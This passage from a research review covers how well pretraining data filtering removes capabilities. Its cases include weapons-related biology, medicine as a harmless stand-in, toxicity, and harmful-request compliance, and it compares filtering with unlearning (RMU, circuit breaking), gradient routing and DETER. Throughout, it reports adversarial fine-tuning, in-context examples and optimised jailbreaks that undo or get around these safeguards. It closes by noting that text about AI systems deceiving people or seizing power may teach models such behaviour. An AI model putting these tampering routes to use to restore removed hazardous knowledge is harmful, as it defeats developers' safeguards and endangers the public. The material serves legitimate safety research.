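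The team got a similar result when it looked for changes to a model's activations that would make it answer more questions correctly. These changes raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but they failed when no options were shown. If the filtered models still had the knowledge, removing the options should not have made so much difference. The team guesses that the changes instead improved the models' general ability to choose between four answers.

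Recovery tests that rely on multiple-choice questions alone can be misleading. In both episodes, a tester who saw only those scores rise might have wrongly concluded that the filter had left the knowledge in place.

### Answers supplied in the prompt

Filtering affects only what the weights hold, so the team also tested how far a filtered model could make up for missing knowledge by reading. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 WMDP papers, each with its answer in the abstract. The models answered the questions twice, once from memory ("closed-book") and once with the abstract in the prompt ("open-book").

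When answering from memory, the filtered models scored close to chance. When given the abstract, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. The small gap may exist because the unfiltered model could combine the abstract with what it already knew.

The filter removed the knowledge needed to answer these questions. The filtered model then learned the answers from the prompt, just as it would have from fine-tuning on the papers. This complicates the word "removal", because the model is still capable of answering the questions if a capability is anything a model can do under some prompt. Its ability to read a technical abstract and use it came from the rest of the training data, and a filter could hardly remove that ability without making the model much worse at ordinary science.

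Unlike filtering, circuit breaking can protect against hazardous text supplied in the prompt, because it interferes with how the model processes such text wherever it comes from. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking did poorly even when given the abstract. But circuit breaking only suppresses the capability, so fine-tuning can undo it. When the team combined fine-tuning with supplied text, every model it tested did well, regardless of its safeguards.

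How much this matters depends on what a misuser needs from a model. O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that a model that depends on a search tool offers limited extra help, because the person could use the search tool directly. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions, but less convincing for a system that can carry out long technical tasks by itself, because such a system does work as well as providing facts. Someone who has the right papers may still lack the time or skill to use them, and a filtered model might partly make up for that.

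The same property could be an advantage for a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company could train a model without the hazardous knowledge and let trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, connect it to a database on the subject. Other users would get the same model without the database. The developer of an open-weight model could not restrict access this way, because it controls neither the weights nor the text that users supply.

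### Public claims and the paper's own caveats

The University of Oxford's press statement, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, made a stronger claim than the evidence supported. In it, Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

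This is fair if it means only that the filtered models had little or nothing stored for further training to bring back, as the benign fine-tuning suggests. But it is wrong about what further training can do. The filtered models' scores rose throughout the adversarial fine-tuning, because the papers themselves gave the models a basis for learning. The team's more careful claim, that the models resist further training but are not immune to it, fits the results better.

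The headline also overstates the result, since the team tested only proxy knowledge and never gave the models a dangerous task. Helping someone make a weapon would also take abilities such as planning, troubleshooting and interpreting images, and these models were too weak to be tested on most of them. The University of Oxford also describes the filter as removing "only the relevant materials", but the keyword list caught about nine times as many documents as the classifier rated likely to be relevant.

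The result is also limited because the models were weak, which left the filter little knowledge to remove. Other open-weight models of roughly this size scored between 52% and 65% on the harder subset, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model. With no options shown, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew the answers to only about 15% of the questions, because 0.15 + 0.85/4 ≈ 0.363. The filter reduced that share to roughly zero.

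A more capable model would have more capability for filtering to remove, but it might also be better at working out the missing facts from the biology that remained. In the experiment with invented drugs, even tiny models recovered many of the deleted facts by reversing permitted statements. Real virology is much harder to reconstruct than a list of drugs and effects, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models showed no sign of doing so. The experiment with those models was too small to show whether a model that can do original scientific work could reconstruct it.

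O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They studied one subject, and they note that attacks like theirs can only set a minimum for what a determined person could get out of a model. They did not look for the missing knowledge inside the network. They published the filtered and unfiltered models partly so that other researchers could do this and find out whether a model that never learned a subject differs internally from one trained not to discuss it.

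## Removing medical text and training against it

Rathi and Radford measured how much training it takes to cancel out a filter on medical text, a measurement O'Brien and colleagues did not make for their own filter. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous capability. They wanted models that were as bad as possible at medicine but still good at everything else, including biology, the closest subject. They counted clinical knowledge, drugs, disease, virology and neurology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

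### Three ways to leave text out

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Rathi and Radford compared three filters:

- Document filtering drops every page that a classifier judges to be medical.
- Token masking keeps the whole page, but training ignores the model's predictions of the medical tokens. The model still reads those tokens as context for the words around them.
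- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a "hidden" marker, so the model neither predicts the token nor reads it.

Masking keeps the sentences intact, but a model may learn something about a medical word by reading it in context. Removing the word prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

Filtering tokens makes sense because most documents contain some medical content. About 23% of documents had no medical tokens, while in 37% medical tokens made up more than a tenth of the text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still lets many medical passages through. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters of different strictness, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filters reduced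 the models' ability in biology less than document filters did.

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling pages. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can describe, to find 600 features related to medicine in one of Google's Gemma models. They labelled a sample of text with these features, then used the labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run. The classifier disagreed with the labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

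Filtering also worked much better when it began at the start of training. By the researchers' measure, models trained normally on medical text for the first 40% of pretraining, with masking only after that, lost about a tenth as much medical ability as models filtered from the start. Early training on a subject evidently has a lasting effect, even if the model never trains on it again.

### How much medicine the models lost

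Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown. Let C be the computation used to train a filtered model, and C₀ the computation that an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. Then

slowdown = C / C₀.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The slowdown grew with model size for every filter, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

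These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to a model √30, or about 5.5, times smaller. The document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, so it still had considerable medical knowledge. The token-removal model did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the figure of 7,000 seems to rely on extrapolating the trend for unfiltered models and is best read as "thousands".

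Loss on medical text also makes token filters look more effective for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. A model that has never been trained to predict medical words will give them low probabilities, however much it has learned about medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this, so they also tested their largest models on exams.

On two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States, both the document-filtered and token-filtered models scored about as well as guessing, though the document-filtered model did somewhat better than the token-filtered models on the American questions and on the medical parts of MMLU. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not noticeably lower scores on other sciences or the humanities. The base models gave similar results when they rated the written-out answers without seeing a list of options, so the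 multiple-choice format does not fully explain the low scores.

The researchers also trained the models to chat, asked them common health questions, and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the answers. The token-filtered models answered correctly 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model (the paper gives both figures). The document-filtered model's accuracy fell less.

Asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with token masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, while the document-filtered model at least linked botulism to contaminated food. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model answered that a cold involves a lack of heat. These models answered as readily as the unfiltered model, but their answers showed little or no relevant knowledge, as we would expect if the interventions had removed it.

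### Tokens to parity

Rathi and Radford tested how well the filtering held up under further training by fine-tuning each model on medical research articles from PubMed. They measured the model's tokens to parity, which is the number of tokens it needed before its loss on other PubMed articles matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size.

For comparison, they used RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, one of the methods that Deeb and Roger had found easy to reverse. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the test of the same name. Like circuit breaking, RMU fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its activations on the target subject. With h(x) and h′(x) again standing for the activations before and after the change, here at one layer, training minimises

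‖h′(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h′(x_r) − h(x_r)‖²,

where x_f is text on the subject to forget and x_r is text on other subjects. The first term pushes the activations on the forgotten subject towards u, a random direction scaled by c, so that later layers receive noise. The second keeps the activations on everything else close to what they were, with α setting how much this matters. An early version of the method, called CUT, aimed for something more meaningful than noise. It computed how the activations changed when a prompt described the model as a novice in the subject instead of an expert, and pushed them that way.

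Among the 1.8-billion-parameter models, token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to reach parity as RMU. Token masking needed 3 times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times as many. With every safeguard, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, but the decline was steepest for RMU, so RMU's disadvantage grew with model size.

Before fine-tuning, RMU had looked like the most thorough method. Its loss on medical text started at 10.73, about three times that of the token-removal model. At that loss, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 46,000, compared with about 1 in 36 for the token-removal model. During fine-tuning, RMU's loss fell steeply within the first few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. A few steps could not have taught the model medicine, so nearly all of this fall came from recovering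 knowledge it already had. A very high loss is better evidence that something is interfering with a model's predictions than that the model lacks the knowledge.

The small advantage of document filtering is harder to interpret. The filter may have left a lot of medicine in the training data, which would fit the slowdown being only 30-fold. Another possibility is that matching a loss on PubMed articles takes less medical knowledge than it seems. Later experiments support the second explanation.

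### Recognising a subject without knowing it

Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on the models' activations to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the difference was smaller in larger models. This suggests that filtering left some trace of medicine in the models.

They then gave the probes a harder task, telling neurology text from infectious disease text. Both samples came from medRxiv, a site for early versions of medical papers. The probes did much worse on models trained with token filtering than on the unfiltered model, but about as well on the document-filtered model. The researchers ran this test only on their smallest models, with 61 million parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

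They suggest that the first task only requires a model to distinguish the kind of text it has trained on from other kinds. Someone who knows no Hungarian can pick out the Hungarian paragraph in an English newspaper, but can't tell whether it is about football or taxes. The second task requires some knowledge of what the text is about.

The first probe therefore succeeded on models that scored at chance on medical exams and attributed botulism to peer pressure. A model can recognise a subject without knowing it, so a tester who had only the probe's result could easily conclude, wrongly, that these models had learned medicine but did not express it. The same caution applies to the probes that Sam and colleagues used on models trained with harm tags.

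The second probe comes closer to measuring knowledge, and its results fit the other evidence that the document filter missed some medical text. But success on it would still be weak evidence of medical knowledge, because words such as "brain" and "infection" also appear in ordinary text, and a model could use them to sort papers without being able to answer clinical questions.

#### Teaching a model to refuse what it doesn't know

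A model that can recognise a subject it knows nothing about should also be able to learn to refuse questions about that subject. The researchers fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The token-masking model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, they ranked in much the same order, though the document-filtered model did better.

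This is evidence against the idea that a model must learn a dangerous subject before it can learn to decline questions about it. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text became worse at recognising toxicity, but Rathi and Radford argue that the two results are compatible. A toxic remark is mostly made of words that the model has seen in harmless contexts, so the model can't recognise it by unfamiliar vocabulary, but a question about arterial blood clots contains words that a filtered model has hardly trained on. If this is right, the benefit should be largest for technical subjects. The token-removal model also shows that one model can both lack the ability to help and refuse to do so.

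### A subject confined to deletable parameters

These filters all depend on a classifier, and the model trains on whatever the classifier misses. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to keep the text and remove what the model learns from it. Each training example produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing blocks part of this gradient so that examples from the target subject mainly adjust a small, designated part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

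The method may work even on examples that nobody labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the designated part has become good at the subject, it helps predict unlabelled text on that subject. The prediction errors on that text are then smaller, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

Researchers tested the idea on children's stories, trying to make a 28-million-parameter model lose its ability with stories that mention trees or forests. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more of that ability than data filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of them, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When all the tree and forest stories were labelled, filtering withstood retraining best, and routing did no better than RMU once the researchers adjusted for the general damage.

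*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a stricter version, tested by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads (the components that pass information between words) and 64 of 4,096 other units. Articles labelled as biology could change only these. On some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved units off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model's loss on the subject, as did a model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model trained with a filter that removed only biology needed 85 million. Reserving units preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter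 did, but reduced general knowledge by about as much as a 5% cut in training computation would.

Deleting the reserved weights removes whatever is stored only there, so the completeness of the removal depends on how much leaked into the other weights. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for removal, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage was higher in smaller models. Removal seemed a little less complete for biology. In the first steps of fine-tuning, the routed model's loss on biology fell faster than that of a comparable model trained with the biology-only filter, which the researchers take to mean that some of the knowledge had been erased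 only superficially.

### Training against medical text

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeats much of Rathi and Radford's experiment, again with medicine as the target subject, using models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. It adds a procedure that uses the filtered-out documents to train the model to be bad at medicine while it learns everything else.

Their filter removed the documents that a classifier rated most medical, up to 20% of all tokens. This caught 99% of the medical documents in a labelled test set, although more than half of the documents it removed were not medical. From the most clearly medical of these, making up 5% of all tokens, they built a set of negative examples. Leaving out the details of the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights), an ordinary step of pretraining is

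θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(ordinary text),

where θ is the weights, ℓ is the loss and η is the size of the step. Once every 50 steps, DETER adds

θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text).

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting the medical text, and c sets the strength of this effect. The extra steps add about 2% to the cost of training.

The table shows how many millions of PubMed tokens each model needed to reach parity.

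| Model size | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

RMU outperforms document filtering here only because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model that was already filtered, whereas Rathi and Radford compared the two as alternatives. DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to a factor of 20 in the largest. They pretrained each model only once and used a weaker setting of c for the largest, so the exact trend is uncertain, but a 20-fold difference is too large to be due to chance variation in one training run.

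Performance on other subjects fell only slightly. In the largest model, loss on general text was 0.01 higher than without any filtering. Performance on biology fell more, as it did with every method, but less than with the token filter or RMU.

The reversed training had to happen during pretraining to have a large effect. Glarou and Jaggi applied the same kind of training, on the same documents, to a filtered model with 521 million parameters after pretraining. This raised the tokens to parity by only 6%, whereas DETER raised them more than 13-fold.

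### How 0.1 million tokens compares with 305 million

The largest model read about 20 tokens per parameter in pretraining, or 20.6 billion in all. The fine-tuning that brought it to parity was a tiny share of that:

- filter alone: 0.10 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.0005%;
- filter with DETER: 2.09 million / 20.6 billion ≈ 0.01%.

In the study of biology related to weapons, training on 305 million tokens, or 0.055% as many as in pretraining, did not bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered model's scores. The filtered medical model needed about 3,000 times fewer tokens, and a share of its pretraining over 100 times smaller. Taken at face value, the medical result suggests that filtering removes almost nothing, while the biology result suggests that it removes a great deal. No experiment has tested why the results differ, so the explanations that follow are inferences.

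The most important difference is probably the measure. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, while tokens to parity depends on how well a model predicts ordinary medical prose, much of which doesn't depend on medical knowledge. A model can cut its loss on research articles by learning how they report statistics, cite other work and arrange their sections. All the models had trained on educational web pages, so even the unfiltered one had room to improve at this style, but it got no fine-tuning. A filtered model could therefore make up for missing medical knowledge by getting better at the style. The gap was also small, since the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning.

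Glarou and Jaggi's own results support this explanation. They also measured the models' loss on the correct answers to medical questions, before fine-tuning and at parity. These are the figures for the 521-million-parameter models, relative to the unfiltered model.

| Method | Medical answers before fine-tuning | Medical answers at parity |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filter | +2.64 | +2.34 |
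| Document filter, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Document filter with DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The filtered model needed 0.12 million tokens of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered one on PubMed articles, but this did not restore its medical knowledge. It was no better at medical questions than before, and the gap of 1.54 means that it gave each token of a correct answer about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. Fine-tuning returned the model that was also treated with RMU almost exactly to the level of the filter alone, so it undid the suppression that RMU added and left the effect of the filter in place. These results are better evidence for removal than the number of tokens needed to reach parity, although fine-tuning on research articles also made the models slightly worse at general questions, which may have hidden a small gain in medicine.

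The Wikipedia experiment supports the same conclusion. It also measured parity by loss, with a model about as large as Glarou and Jaggi's second smallest, but its filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens instead of 0.12 million. That is over 2% of pretraining and about two thirds of all the biology text in the collection. The pretraining, fine-tuning and test texts were all Wikipedia articles, so the filtered models had no new style to learn and could reach parity only by learning biology. Glarou and Jaggi may also have fine-tuned more efficiently, since they searched for the fastest way to bring each model to parity, but that seems unlikely to account for a 700-fold difference.

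Model size doesn't help explain the gap between medicine and biology, and may make it more puzzling. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, and larger filtered medical models needed slightly fewer tokens, so the 6.9-billion-parameter biology models should have caught up sooner. But they were trained on about 80 tokens per parameter instead of 20, so the unfiltered model may have been harder to match.

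The subject probably matters as well. Health comes up in news stories, biographies and recipes, and most of the web pages in Rathi and Radford's data contained at least a few medical tokens, so a model can learn a good deal of medicine without reading any medical documents. The biology in the other study was far more specialised, and a model that wasn't trained on the relevant papers would rarely have seen the same facts elsewhere.

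Each filter caught 98% or 99% of the relevant documents in its own test set, so a weak filter doesn't obviously explain the quick return to parity in medicine. But filtering out medical documents still leaves medical sentences in other documents, and neither figure includes those.

### Slower learning as removal or as an obstacle

DETER makes medicine slower to learn than filtering does, for two possible reasons. The reversed training may cancel what the model picks up from medical text that the filter missed, so that less knowledge remains. Or it may change the network so that medicine becomes harder to learn, whatever the model already knows. Only the first would be removal, since the second would make the model resist tampering without any further loss of knowledge.

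The size of DETER's effect suggests that much of it comes from an obstacle to learning medicine rather than from missing knowledge. Token filtering removes medical passages that document filtering leaves in, so it should produce a model that knows less medicine. Yet the largest token-filtered model needed only 0.23 million tokens to reach parity, about a ninth of what the DETER model needed. Missing knowledge could fully explain that gap only if DETER removed far more of it than token filtering did.

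The losses before fine-tuning also suggest suppression. The largest DETER model's loss on PubMed articles was 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 for the filter alone. This means the DETER model gave the correct words thousands of times less probability than the unfiltered model did. A lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain so large a gap, because a model without that knowledge can still make sensible guesses from grammar and context. The reversed training taught the model to avoid the correct words, and it had to use medical text to do so.

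Deeb and Roger count knowledge as removed only if the weights contain no information about the answer. DETER may not meet that definition, because it trains against documents that contain correct medical statements, and training that lowers the probability of a correct statement can also record which statement is correct. Korbak and colleagues' unlikelihood training raises the same problem. If a model ranked the true answer as the least likely of four more often than chance, it would still hold the information. Glarou and Jaggi did not test for this, and they leave open whether their models differ from filtered ones in the medical knowledge that remains or in how the network organises what it has learned.

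Two of Glarou and Jaggi's side experiments show that resistance to retraining and a lack of medical knowledge do not always go together. In the smallest model, reversed training increased the fine-tuning needed for parity even when medical text was left in the ordinary training data. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model trained this way might have room to keep its medical knowledge despite the suppression. In the other experiment, ordinary and reversed training shared the optimiser's running record of past gradients. The models then appeared to have far less medical knowledge, with a loss on PubMed 25 above normal in one case instead of 8. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the models ended up slightly easier to retrain.

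Some evidence favours removal. At parity, the 521-million-parameter DETER model was still worse at medical questions than the model with only a document filter, by 0.78. But by then it was also worse at general questions, by 0.56, so perhaps only a small part of the difference is specific to medicine. In longer runs, up to 0.08% of pretraining, the two largest DETER models remained behind the document-filtered models on medical questions and ended level with the token-filtered ones. One would expect this if the obstacle wears off and leaves a model with about as little medical knowledge as a good token filter would have, but it would also fit an obstacle that had not yet worn off completely.

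Which explanation is right matters little to someone who wants to retrain an open-weight model. Every method reached parity, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the amounts of training were small. The 2.09 million tokens that DETER withstood are roughly 1.5 million words, or about fifteen to twenty books.

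## Removing toxic text and text about misaligned AI

The filters for biology and medicine kept facts out of a model. Developers also filter pretraining data for toxic text, but there they mainly want to change how the model behaves, and the evidence that filtering does this durably is much weaker. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, even found that adding toxic text to pretraining made it easier to get good behaviour from a model later. (They are not the Li and colleagues who fine-tuned SafeLM.)

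### Adding toxic text on purpose

The researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of C4 and 4chan data. C4 is a collection of cleaned web pages, and 4chan is an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

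They expected toxic text to help because of how networks store concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, but a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j,

where v_i is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction for concept i. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If toxicity is highly entangled with some harmless concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs its use of the harmless one. In a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and became less so as the researchers supplied more examples of them.

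To look for the same effect in Olmo-1B, the researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan than in the model trained only on C4. The larger change was that more heads had high accuracy. The number of high-accuracy heads matters for steering, which shifts the activations of selected heads away from toxicity while the model writes, because the researchers steered only 30 heads.

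They then compared ways of making the models less toxic, using 3,000 prompts each from the ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts collections. An automatic scorer rated the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. In the table, supervised fine-tuning means training on example answers, and preference training means training the model to favour the better of two answers.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
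|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it rose again at larger shares.

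Strong steering also damaged both models, especially the 4chan model. Its loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. It is fairer to compare the models at settings that do similar damage. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 and scored 8.2 on ToxiGen and 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts. With strong steering, the clean model had a loss of 2.88 and scored 19.8 and 13.3. The 4chan model was therefore far better on ToxiGen and slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. Weak steering gives stronger evidence for including toxic data, because the 4chan model with weak steering beat the clean model with medium steering on both tests and had a lower loss.

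The researchers also tried automatically optimised jailbreaks on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, these succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

All of these methods suppress toxic output without removing the ability to produce it. A model that has trained on billions of words of 4chan can write abuse, and steering, like SafeBeam, leaves the weights unchanged. Li and colleagues accept this. They start from earlier findings that alignment training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without deleting it, and argue that developers might as well give the model a clearer concept of toxicity. They did not fine-tune their treated models to see how quickly the toxicity would return.

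The clean model is better evidence on whether filtering removes the capability. Its training data contained almost no toxic text, yet it scored 41.4 on ToxiGen, only eight points below the model trained on 4chan data. Leaving out the toxic text made the model somewhat less likely to write abuse, but it could still do so.

#### An earlier sign of the trade-off

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, had already found that filtering out toxic text can make models worse at recognising it. They pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 from which they had removed documents above various toxicity scores. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it, even though the researchers had fine-tuned every model on labelled examples. The models best at recognising toxicity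 were trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of the data.

The toxicity filter therefore weakened a capability that developers usually want to keep. The strictest filter also lowered scores on general question answering by 2.7% on average, though Longpre and colleagues note that this may simply reflect having less data, since that filter kept only 61% of it. They found that filtering out low-quality text improved performance, but that finding may not hold for longer training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models trained on unfiltered data eventually overtook those trained on quality-filtered data, and larger models did so sooner.

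### Testing SafeLM's filtered model

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering harmful text in general would hold up as well as their biology filter had. They used two 1.7-billion-parameter assistants made by the SafeLM team, one pretrained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers, then tested them on 250 other requests from the same collection. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the model tried to comply and whether it succeeded.

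The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones. They were also much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful requests with answers. A few examples can show a model what kind of reply to give but can't supply the content of answers to 250 different requests, so the models already had most of what they needed for those answers.

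Circuit breaking was effective here and filtering did little, almost the reverse of the biology results, where filtering remained effective and circuit breaking soon failed. But O'Brien and colleagues trained the circuit breakers on the same collection of requests they used for the tests, which probably made the circuit breakers more effective. They also caution that the models were small and that the findings may not extend to large ones.

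The models that the SafeLM team and Sam and colleagues trained only on safe pages had also done poorly.

### Facts in few documents and habits in many

The SafeLM team and Li and colleagues had both suggested that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. But the biology filter did not backfire, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small part of the training data, such as scientific facts, but not on dispositions that need no precise knowledge, such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests.

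This fits the results so far, including those of Rathi and Radford, whose model learned to refuse health questions without knowing medicine. But the biology and SafeLM results are hard to compare because the models differed in size and training, the filters had different targets, and the biology test measured factual knowledge while the SafeLM test depended heavily on willingness to help. Nobody seems to have run a cleaner experiment that filters one collection of text and measures both the model's knowledge of the subject and its willingness to help with it.

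A rival explanation, which doesn't involve understanding, is that toxic remarks consist mostly of ordinary words, so a model that has learned English can put together an insult it has never read. Also, no filter catches all the toxic text. According to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents had a toxicity score of at least 0.5 out of 1, and a model trained to predict such documents will learn some of the structure of toxic language. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that common filters based on web addresses catch pornography but miss other kinds of abuse, while word lists remove pages that discuss a slur without using it offensively. Rewriting toxic passages also leaves a good deal of toxicity. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), it lowered the probability of toxic output from a version of GPT-2 from 0.42 to 0.18.

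A rough calculation shows why missed documents might matter more for toxicity than for biology. The biology filter's classifier flagged about 0.94% of 410 million web documents, or roughly 3.9 million. If 4.3% of a collection that size were toxic, that would be about 17.6 million. Suppose a filter caught 98% of each:

- biology: 3.9 million × 0.02 ≈ 77,000 documents left;
- toxic text: 17.6 million × 0.02 ≈ 353,000 documents left.

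The 353,000 toxic documents and 77,000 biology documents that remain after filtering are both large numbers, less than a factor of five apart, but the documents differ more in what they teach. Nearly every toxic document gives the model practice at being abusive. The biology documents are spread over thousands of separate facts, and a model can answer a question about one of those facts only if the right document got through or the answer follows from something else it has read.

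On this view, filtering fails when a model can still learn the unwanted fact or disposition from the remaining data. This would also explain why filters sometimes fail on facts, as when models worked out the effects of invented drugs from permitted statements. O'Brien and colleagues' distinction is still a useful guide, because precise facts tend to be rarer and harder to infer than rudeness.

The rival explanation does not easily account for one SafeLM result, in which the filtered model was more vulnerable than the unfiltered one to prompts with examples. If a filtered model merely picks up toxic or harmful behaviour from what remains after filtering, the two models should be about equally vulnerable. The result suggests that the unfiltered model had learned something useful from harmful text, such as what a refusal or a disapproving reply looks like, but a single pair of small models is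 weak evidence.

#### Unsafe drafts with critiques

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) provide better-controlled evidence that harmful text can strengthen a good disposition. They made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters and varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. For those tokens, one copy was trained on ordinary web pages and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. All six then had identical post-training.

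After instruction tuning, the copy trained on unsafe drafts refused harmful requests no more often than the web copy. Preference training on general data then reduced refusals by 24.0 percentage points in the copy trained on unsafe drafts and by 32.2 in the web copy. The difference held across three repetitions, and a similar one appeared in another model family. A copy trained on general writing about values and model behaviour gained little or no protection.

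Since the drafts came with critiques, the experiment can't show whether the harmful text itself was necessary. The safety text also had to come last, and it had almost no effect when it was a very small share of all the training so far. The experiment does show that two models can refuse equally often and still differ in how durable their refusals are. This is a difference in how strongly the models are disposed to refuse, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether the models' capabilities also differed.

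### Text about misaligned AI

Pretraining data also contain a great deal of writing about AI systems, much of it about systems that deceive people or seize power. *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) raised the possibility that models learn to behave this way from such text. Developers who filter it out would be trying to prevent a disposition, but they could identify the text by its subject.

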